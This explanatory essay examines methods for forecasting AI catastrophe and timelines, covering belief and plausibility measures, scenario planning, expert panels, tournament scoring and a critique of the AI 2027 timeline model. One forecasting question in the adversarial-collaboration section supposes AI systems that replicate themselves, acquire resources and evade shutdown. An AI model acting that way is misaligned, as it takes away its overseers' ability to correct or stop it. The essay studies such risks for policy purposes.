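The forecasting methods depend on questions with known outcomes, and an AI catastrophe has never happened. For such events, some researchers therefore want to estimate a probability and also ask how much evidence it rests on, test plans against several possible futures, or have people who disagree work out where they differ. These methods can make a judgment clearer and more useful, but there is little evidence that they make it more accurate.

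### What a probability leaves out

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to the habit of asking experts only for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause an apocalypse. Lohn distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. Probability handles randomness well, but Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance.

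Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three hidden sides. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. There are several reasonable ways to express how strongly to expect a star:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side in six definitely has one, so belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Probability is 1/3, or about 33%, for someone who assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones.
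- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank but the other four could all have stars, so plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.

Lohn writes an assessment of catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For a star on the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The measures follow from these numbers:

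belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% may therefore mean very different things:

| Assessment [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

Two experts can both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% while differing in how much they claim to know. The first claims to know everything relevant, like someone who has seen every side of a four-sided die and found a star on one of them. The second has almost no evidence, but what little there is counts three to one against catastrophe. A government might reasonably pay for more research after hearing the second expert and see little point in it after hearing the first.

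The second expert's 25% is an odd number, though, because Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance, so a little evidence produces the same probability as a complete set. If the expert instead split the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability would be 49.9% (and 42% for the die). Some of the ambiguity in "25%" therefore comes from the choice of formula, and an analyst could remove that part by asking experts how they reached their numbers.

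The measures become harder to use when an analyst combines several experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on how the analyst interprets the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which rule the analyst uses:

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4% | 4% |
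| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence. Dempster's discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's counts those combinations as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging, is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. Lohn calculates the first three rows, and the fourth applies Lohn's pooling formula to the same two statements. Those statements can give a belief from 3% to 32%, depending on the method. Many AI experts have read the same research, so an analyst who treated them as independent would often be wrong.

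Lohn acknowledges that the rules can also produce paradoxes. Suppose one engineer is 99% certain that a bug caused a failure and 1% certain that a power cut did. Another is 99% certain that sabotage caused the failure and also gives 1% to a power cut. Both engineers thought a power cut very unlikely, but Dempster's rule makes it certain because it is the only explanation that neither of them excluded.

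Belief and plausibility are also hard to score. The Brier score grades a single number, and outcomes could hardly contradict a forecaster who always claimed near-total ignorance, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. The measures may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. Testing this would take many catastrophes, which Lohn hopes will never happen. Lohn doesn't claim that the measures are more accurate, and recommends them mainly because they help people think and communicate about risk.

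Choosing what to do still requires weighting the possible outcomes. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. It is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 10%. A belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% fall on either side of that threshold, so they don't settle whether to buy it. A government could decide by always planning for the worst, but it would then have to spend heavily on every danger that nobody understands. Nathaniel Cooke, whose survey of risk research criticises forecasters for relying on too few methods, accepts that numbers are useful for comparing courses of action, especially when reducing one risk would increase another.

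These would be strong objections to abandoning probabilities, but Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for them, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The extra questions take little extra effort. Experts can also convey much of the same information with probabilities, by saying how far a particular finding would move them. An expert who would stay at 25% whatever next year's tests show is making a different claim from one who would move from 25% to 5% or 60% depending on the results. If both experts also forecast the test results, someone can score those forecasts a year later.

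### Planning for several futures

Scenario planners test how well a plan would work in several possible futures, without first judging which is most likely. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that recommends this approach for AI policy, argues that AI experts disagree too much to be a reliable guide, and that forecasters often have no similar past events to take a base rate from.

A planner chooses a few uncertain features of the world and combines their possible values. One of the organisation's examples has three possible arrival times for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work): in about five years, in about 20, or no time soon. It combines these with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Considering the features together can change a planner's preferences. More time to prepare is usually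 an advantage, but if safety is easy, a planner might prefer to get AGI's benefits sooner.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield chose features of AI development that had 486 possible combinations. They assessed the features separately rather than in combination, so they could not see how most of them interacted. Kilian and colleagues started with 14 features and more than 15 million combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios by surveying experts and looking for clusters in the answers. Those scenarios are therefore only as reliable as the expert forecasts behind them, and doubts about such forecasts were one reason for using scenarios.

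Scenarios can still make a precise forecast less necessary. Suppose an agency rates how well three plans would work, out of 10, and considers only two possible dates for AGI:

| Plan | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures now | 8 | 2 |
| Long-term training of specialists | 1 | 9 |
| Some of each | 6 | 6 |

The mixed plan has the best expected result if the probability of the five-year scenario is between about 38% and 67%. The agency doesn't have to distinguish a probability of 45% from one of 55%, but it needs to know if the probability is only 10%. Convergence Analysis accepts that such judgments are needed. It expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone eventually has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

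There is little evidence on how well scenario planning works, and Cooke calls the lack of rigorous tests of such methods a major gap in the research. Scenarios that make no definite predictions are hard to prove wrong, and a scenario can look mistaken because people foresaw the problem and prevented it. The few encouraging studies Cooke mentions concern a different method, in which panels of experts repeatedly discuss and vote on emerging issues.

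A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than it is. Details make a story easier to imagine, but each one makes it less probable, because more things have to happen. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 33% chance. This may help explain why writing scenarios made predictions less accurate in Tetlock's experiments.

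Sceptics about AI catastrophe often similarly argue that too many things would have to go wrong. But even if each story is unlikely, the total risk may not be low. Ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, would together give a probability of about 18%. Anyone who uses scenarios to estimate a risk therefore has to consider how many other routes there are, including ones that would make dull stories.

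### Two proposals for combining scenarios and forecasts

If scenarios help people think of possibilities and forecasts help them weigh those possibilities, it makes sense to use both. Stebbins and colleagues recommend that analysts at US intelligence agencies use forecasting within familiar techniques, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, rather than as a replacement for them. For instance, a red team that doubted a report's conclusion could turn its main objection into a question with a deadline and put a probability on it. Stebbins and colleagues expect the combination to improve analysts' judgments about the future, but their summary of the paper reports no measured gain in accuracy.

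The integrated strategic forecasting method from RAND and Metaculus is more specific. Its AI example asks how the AI landscape will change now that agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have shipped as desktop products. The method has five steps, which are easiest to follow with some invented details:

1. Settle the scope. Managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results agree on the topic, aims and time period. A cybersecurity official might ask about office use of agents over the next two years.
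2. Turn scenarios into questions. The group writes several scenarios, identifies what would drive each one, and looks for early signs of it. In one scenario, companies give agents free access to their files, and in another, a serious breach leads companies to withdraw that access. The group could then ask whether a regulator will blame a desktop agent for a data breach by a certain date. It keeps the questions with the most informative answers.
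3. Draw a forecasting map. The map groups the questions by the signs and drivers they concern and shows which matter most.
4. Feed the forecasts back into the scenarios. If the probability of a breach rises from 10% to 40%, the second scenario deserves more attention. If a question has a surprising answer, the group re-examines the assumptions it contradicts.
5. Brief the decision-makers, then repeat the process in time with their planning cycle.

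The fourth step is in effect a key assumptions check prompted by events, which is better than listing assumptions once and never revisiting them. The method can still miss important possibilities, because a group will not write questions about a scenario it has not thought of. RAND and Metaculus call their approach exploratory, and they have not reported that it makes forecasts more accurate. Researchers could test whether it does by giving two groups the same AI topic, having only one of them use the scenarios, and scoring both on the same questions, which neither group wrote.

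### What eight weeks of structured argument changed

The second step requires choosing informative questions, which is difficult when people disagree about what the answers would mean. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to choose such questions through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament had barely changed the views of either specialists or superforecasters. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged properly with each other's arguments.

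The new project had 22 participants, whom the researchers chose for their opposing views on AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the researchers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

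Participants debated on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On the calls they summarised each other's views, then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising questions and about an hour each on four. For each question they estimated the probability that the answer would be "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

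"Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The two groups' estimates of its probability by 2100 changed very little:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, which was in the news after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part in the debates, so it can't show how much of even this small change came from argument.

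The cruxes are more informative. The table gives the median answers to five of them, for participants who had started at about 25% (concerned) and 0.1% (sceptics):

| Question, for 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned | Chance of "yes": sceptics | Risk if "yes": concerned | Risk if "yes": sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
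| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue the goals people intend | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A theoretical solution would have greatly reassured the concerned participants but would not have changed the median sceptic's view at all. Many sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Some popular debate topics, such as whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, made no difference to the median member of either group.

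The question about replication and shutdown, which named the testing organisation METR (then called ARC Evals), did most to bring the groups together. In one typical pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would barely change the sceptic's forecast but would raise the concerned participant's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. A "no" would lower the concerned participant's forecast to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecast gave "yes" a 22% chance, so on average the gap would shrink by only about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues, who used a logarithmic measure, put the reduction at about 5%.

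Arithmetic partly explains this small effect. A consistent person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't think they have more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%. A firm sceptic could not have expected any single question to bring them anywhere near 20%. A combination of surprising answers might have a much larger effect, but the researchers did not ask about combinations.

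The groups disagreed less about whether AI would become powerful than about what would happen afterwards. Both thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. When the researchers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The groups' disagreement was largely about how soon and how completely things might go wrong, rather than whether AI is dangerous. Knowing this is more useful to a government than knowing that one group said 20% and the other 0.12%.

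Each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. But a reader who commented on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the project it ran, noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's point that survival would also require many things to go right.

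Lohn suggests that the groups may also have agreed more than their probabilities showed. Sceptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and concerned participants at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, even though they had the same belief in catastrophe and differed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Judging by the reasons the real groups gave, Lohn thinks they probably differed in belief as well, but nobody asked them the extra questions needed to settle this.

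Readers also debated the concerned group's reliance on long theoretical arguments. One suggested that people who expect something unprecedented have to rely on theory, because they are arguing against the historical record. Another agreed that this was probably true, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. This warning is reasonable, but most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolved within two years, so their skepticism is weaker evidence about the year 2100.

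Partial results like these are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in them about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Agreement would not have proved anyone right, since two groups can converge on a mistake. Most of the project's questions will have answers by the end of 2030, which will show whose short-range forecasts were better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much those results should affect trust in the same people's estimates for 2100.

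## Whether a forecasting record carries over to AI timelines

The best evidence for scored forecasting comes from questions that resolve within about a year. Questions in the IARPA tournaments stayed open for about three months on average, but a timeline judgment may concern a date decades away, in a field that is changing quickly. People who trust good forecasters on AI timelines think the habits behind a good record, such as starting from base rates and admitting uncertainty, should help over any period. Sceptics reply that nobody has shown this, and that a base rate is a poor guide once the conditions behind it have changed.

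Small disagreements also grow with time. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI ability to double every seven months and another expects it to double every four and a half months. After a year their forecasts differ by a factor of about two, which a noisy test could hide. After five years they differ by a factor of 27. The two forecasters could have almost equally good records on one-year questions and still differ widely in their forecasts for the next decade.

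### The Persuasion Tournament, three years on

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, covering periods from a few years to the rest of the century. Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind about the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores for the 38 questions that had answers by 2025.

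Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

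The groups were not equally accurate on AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
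| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that figure would be right only if the results were independent. All four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than one alone.

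Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters were closer on both forecasts. They may have been more doubtful about new technology in general, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI. If so, their overall score is a poor guide to how much to trust them on AI timelines.

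The group median did about one standard deviation better than the typical individual. There was weak evidence that it also beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation, which did about as well.

Participants' short-range accuracy in the tournament was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to believe, but for now nobody can settle an argument about long-run risk by pointing to who scored best in this tournament. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. The scores came from 38 questions, many of them easy, and may not have separated skilled forecasters from lucky ones very well. Even a strong correlation, though, would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about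 2100, not whether they are right.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute is now running a larger test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult people like them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The surveys began in June 2025 and will run monthly for at least three years. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

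The panel, known as LEAP, asks about both the near and the distant future, so researchers can again check whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive long-range views. It also pays people partly by their accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honesty. Under the Brier score, one such rule, someone who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 by saying 60% and a worse score of 0.33 by saying 90%.

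Some distant or vague outcomes are hard to score, so LEAP sometimes asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will say. In one question, they predicted what share of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid", and Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that nobody had asked for that probability. The share and the probability can be very different, since someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of it won't. The institute then corrected the wording. Scoring the answers in 2031 would not have exposed the mistake, because only the description of the forecasts was wrong.

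The panel gave its view of AGI in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Again the question was whether and when most panellists would agree that it existed:

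| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it happens before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

The 2050 date assumes that AGI happens at all. An expert who gave both median answers, a 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption and an 80% chance that AGI ever happens, would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. The median expert also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, which makes 60% overall. That expert would therefore put the overall chance at 50% only in the late 2050s, rather than in 2050.

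The update repeated only one question from the first survey nine months earlier, about AI's impact by 2040, so it can't show whether the panel's AGI date has moved. Forecasters rated that impact on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

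The same survey asked experts to forecast the "time horizon" measured by the testing organisation METR. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI model succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert an hour. The longest 80% time horizon measured was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

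The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours almost exactly matches a doubling every seven months, the long-run rate METR had measured. Yet the median expert gave only a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the same doubling rate, starting from 1.5 hours, would reach eight hours in about September 2027. Experts therefore seem to have expected the trend to hold for eight months and then slow considerably. They may have had good reasons, but trend extrapolation did at least as well as the group median in the Persuasion Tournament, so the burden is on them to justify expecting a slowdown.

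Other results also came in above the forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that 33% meant five problems out of 15, only two more than earlier models had solved between them. That makes the jump less impressive, but the model still reached the median forecast for 2030 within months.

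On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 on the first three of its four levels. Some panellists who doubted that AI would soon do important mathematics pointed out that models could solve fewer than 10% of the problems on the fourth and hardest level. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that level, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

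These are individual results, not a full scoring of the panel, and the institute picked some of them because they were surprising. They concern what AI can do in tests, but LEAP also asks about drug sales, electricity use and driverless taxis. Forecasters who underestimate AI's test results could still overestimate these other outcomes.

### A 60% forecast and the Riemann hypothesis

One LEAP question already has something close to an answer. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

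On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the other six. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

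If the proof counts, the Brier score for the 2040 forecast, on the scale from 0 to 1, is:

(0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

That is better than the 0.25 for saying 50%, but it shows almost nothing about calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts fail four times in ten, and each failure scores 0.36. Checking calibration takes many 60% forecasts. With 50 independent ones, a calibrated forecaster would usually see between 46% and 74% of the events happen, but with only one, the share must be 0% or 100%. Having 277 experts answer the question doesn't help, because they all forecast the same event.

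The outcome is useful evidence about which panellists had the better view of this question, though it is only one event. A tenth of the experts put the probability for 2040 at 95% or more, and a tenth put it at 10% or less, so the proof was at least nine and a half times as probable on the first group's forecasts as on the second's. Some of the optimists were right partly for the wrong reason. Many relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that people later linked to a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equation.

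The panel's forecasts for earlier dates look worse. The proof came about 14 months after the survey, and the median expert had given only a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. If the question resolves "yes", that forecast will score 0.81. But the resolution depends on reports from the Clay institute, which awards a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Recognition of the one earlier solution took seven years.

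Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule before answering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The scores depend on when the Clay institute acts:

| Clay institute reports a solution | Median expert: 2027, 2030, 2040 | Median expert's average | Mayland's average |
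|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.81, 0.64, 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Between 2028 and 2030 | 0.01, 0.64, 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Between 2031 and 2040 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The same forecasts of the same proof could therefore earn anything from an excellent score to a very bad one. The first row is possible because a credible report of a solution is enough to resolve the question, and that report might come before any prize. In the last row, the median expert would look very well informed, even though they had thought a proof before 2028 was unlikely. A precise resolution rule makes forecasts easier to score, but the score can then measure how quickly an institution works.

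Mayland also carried out a premortem, considering that he or she might have overestimated how hard such problems are for a machine, or believed too much hype. Mayland judged the first error more likely, and the proof has supported that judgment. This is a good example of a structured technique in a forecast, but it can't show that the technique helped, because Mayland also gave a lot of weight to the statement from Google DeepMind.

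Many of the panel's doubters relied on the base rate instead, pointing out that mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. At that average rate, the chance of anyone solving another would have been about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by 2030. The panel's medians of 10% and 20% were very close to these figures, perhaps by coincidence. Starting from a base rate is usually good advice, but this one came from a period when only humans were working on the problems.

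### An assumptions check on AI 2027

Some people build a model of AI progress instead of asking a panel. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent during 2027. An accompanying timelines model estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. *AI 2027* presents 2027 as a plausible date but does not claim it is the most likely one.

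That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model and its code line by line. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) is in effect a long key assumptions check. It mainly criticizes how the model extended METR's time horizons. The model assigned about 40% probability to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

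The superexponential curve started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then a geometric series:

time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first ten take about 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours, and the next ten take only ten months. The total approaches 45 months as the doublings continue, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting point. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most common arrival date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

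An infinite result doesn't automatically make the curve useless, because a formula can be a good approximation over a short period. But titotal argued that such an odd choice needed strong evidence, and found little. One of the authors' arguments was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal showed, this would make progress look faster than it really was, so it counted against the authors' conclusion. The check found several other problems:

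- The curve that the authors called exponential also grew faster than exponentially, because the model added a speed-up from AI helping with AI research.
- Running that speed-up backwards implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the authors had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.
- The authors had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but the simulation didn't use it. It used dates that the forecasters had set by judgment.
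- A graph that the authors shared as their prediction did not come from the model.

Finally, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecast therefore depended mainly on which shape the modeller found plausible.

### How the authors replied, and how their predictions did

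Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, thanked titotal and awarded a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph was not representative, dropped the argument about release dates, and promised to explain more clearly where they had used judgment, but they did not accept that the model's main conclusion was wrong. They argued that a forecast of something this new has to estimate factors for which there is little data, because leaving them out would be worse. They still thought superexponential growth plausible, because an AI that can do a task lasting 100 years probably needs few new skills to do one lasting 1,000. They also called their model the least bad one available and invited others to build a better one.

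One dissatisfied reader replied that intuitions from people with a good record on AI deserve weight, but are a different kind of evidence from a simple extrapolation of measured trends. Another saw the model mainly as a check that the authors' wider view didn't contradict known trends. Both readings seem fair, and either would have made the forecast less impressive to the many people who thought it was based on the graphs. A suspicious reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, but had missed many of the other problems that titotal found.

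Lifland had updated the model shortly before the critique appeared, moving its median dates to 2029 and 2030, so titotal can't take credit for that change. The reply first said the critique would not significantly move the authors' overall median, but Lifland later edited this to say it plausibly would. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced the model with one it described as significantly improved. A further revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the timelines slightly shorter again.

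Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimating that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this method a worse guide. An AI 2027 co-author commented for the AI Futures Project (2026) that the grade was arguably too harsh, because the scenario had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025.

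At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### What the check found that scoring would not

Scoring the predictions showed that the scenario was too fast in 2025, which the critique could not have shown. Titotal deliberately offered no alternative forecast. The critique also left open whether METR's recent fast growth would last or was a temporary bump, and only time could answer that. The table shows where a horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025 would be 13 months later under different assumptions, leaving out the extra speed-up from AI-assisted research:

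| Assumption | Horizon in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months (METR's long-run rate) | 0.9 hours |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 1.9 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 2.4 hours |
| Doubles every 3.5 months (METR's rate for 2024–25) | 3.3 hours |
| METR's result for the Mythos preview | 3.1 hours |

Growth stayed fast, and on this measure progress was quicker than the disputed curve implied. Anyone who dismissed short timelines because the forecasting model was badly built would have drawn the wrong lesson. But a constant 3.5-month doubling time fits this result better than the superexponential curve does, and the two give completely different forecasts for 2029. One result from one model isn't enough to determine which curve is right.

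Scoring the forecast would have exposed some of the other faults late or not at all. The model gave a wide range of dates, so almost no single arrival date could have refuted it. If superhuman coders had appeared in 2027, the forecast would have scored well even though its most common date hardly depended on what AI could do at the start. Other faults, such as a graph that came from somewhere else and a fitted curve that the simulation never used, couldn't be found from a score and required someone to read the code.

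This is one of the better pieces of evidence for checking assumptions, because the authors conceded several of the errors within weeks. But it is a single case, and titotal is a skilled modeller who had the code, plenty of time and no stake in the forecast. A team that spends an hour listing its own assumptions lacks these advantages. The case also can't show that the check made the forecast more accurate, since nobody will know the right date until it arrives.

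### When a whole panel is wrong in the same direction

Averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person, so if every panellist underestimates AI progress, the average and the median will too, however large the panel. This is roughly what happened with the AI forecasts in the Persuasion Tournament, and the early LEAP results look similar.

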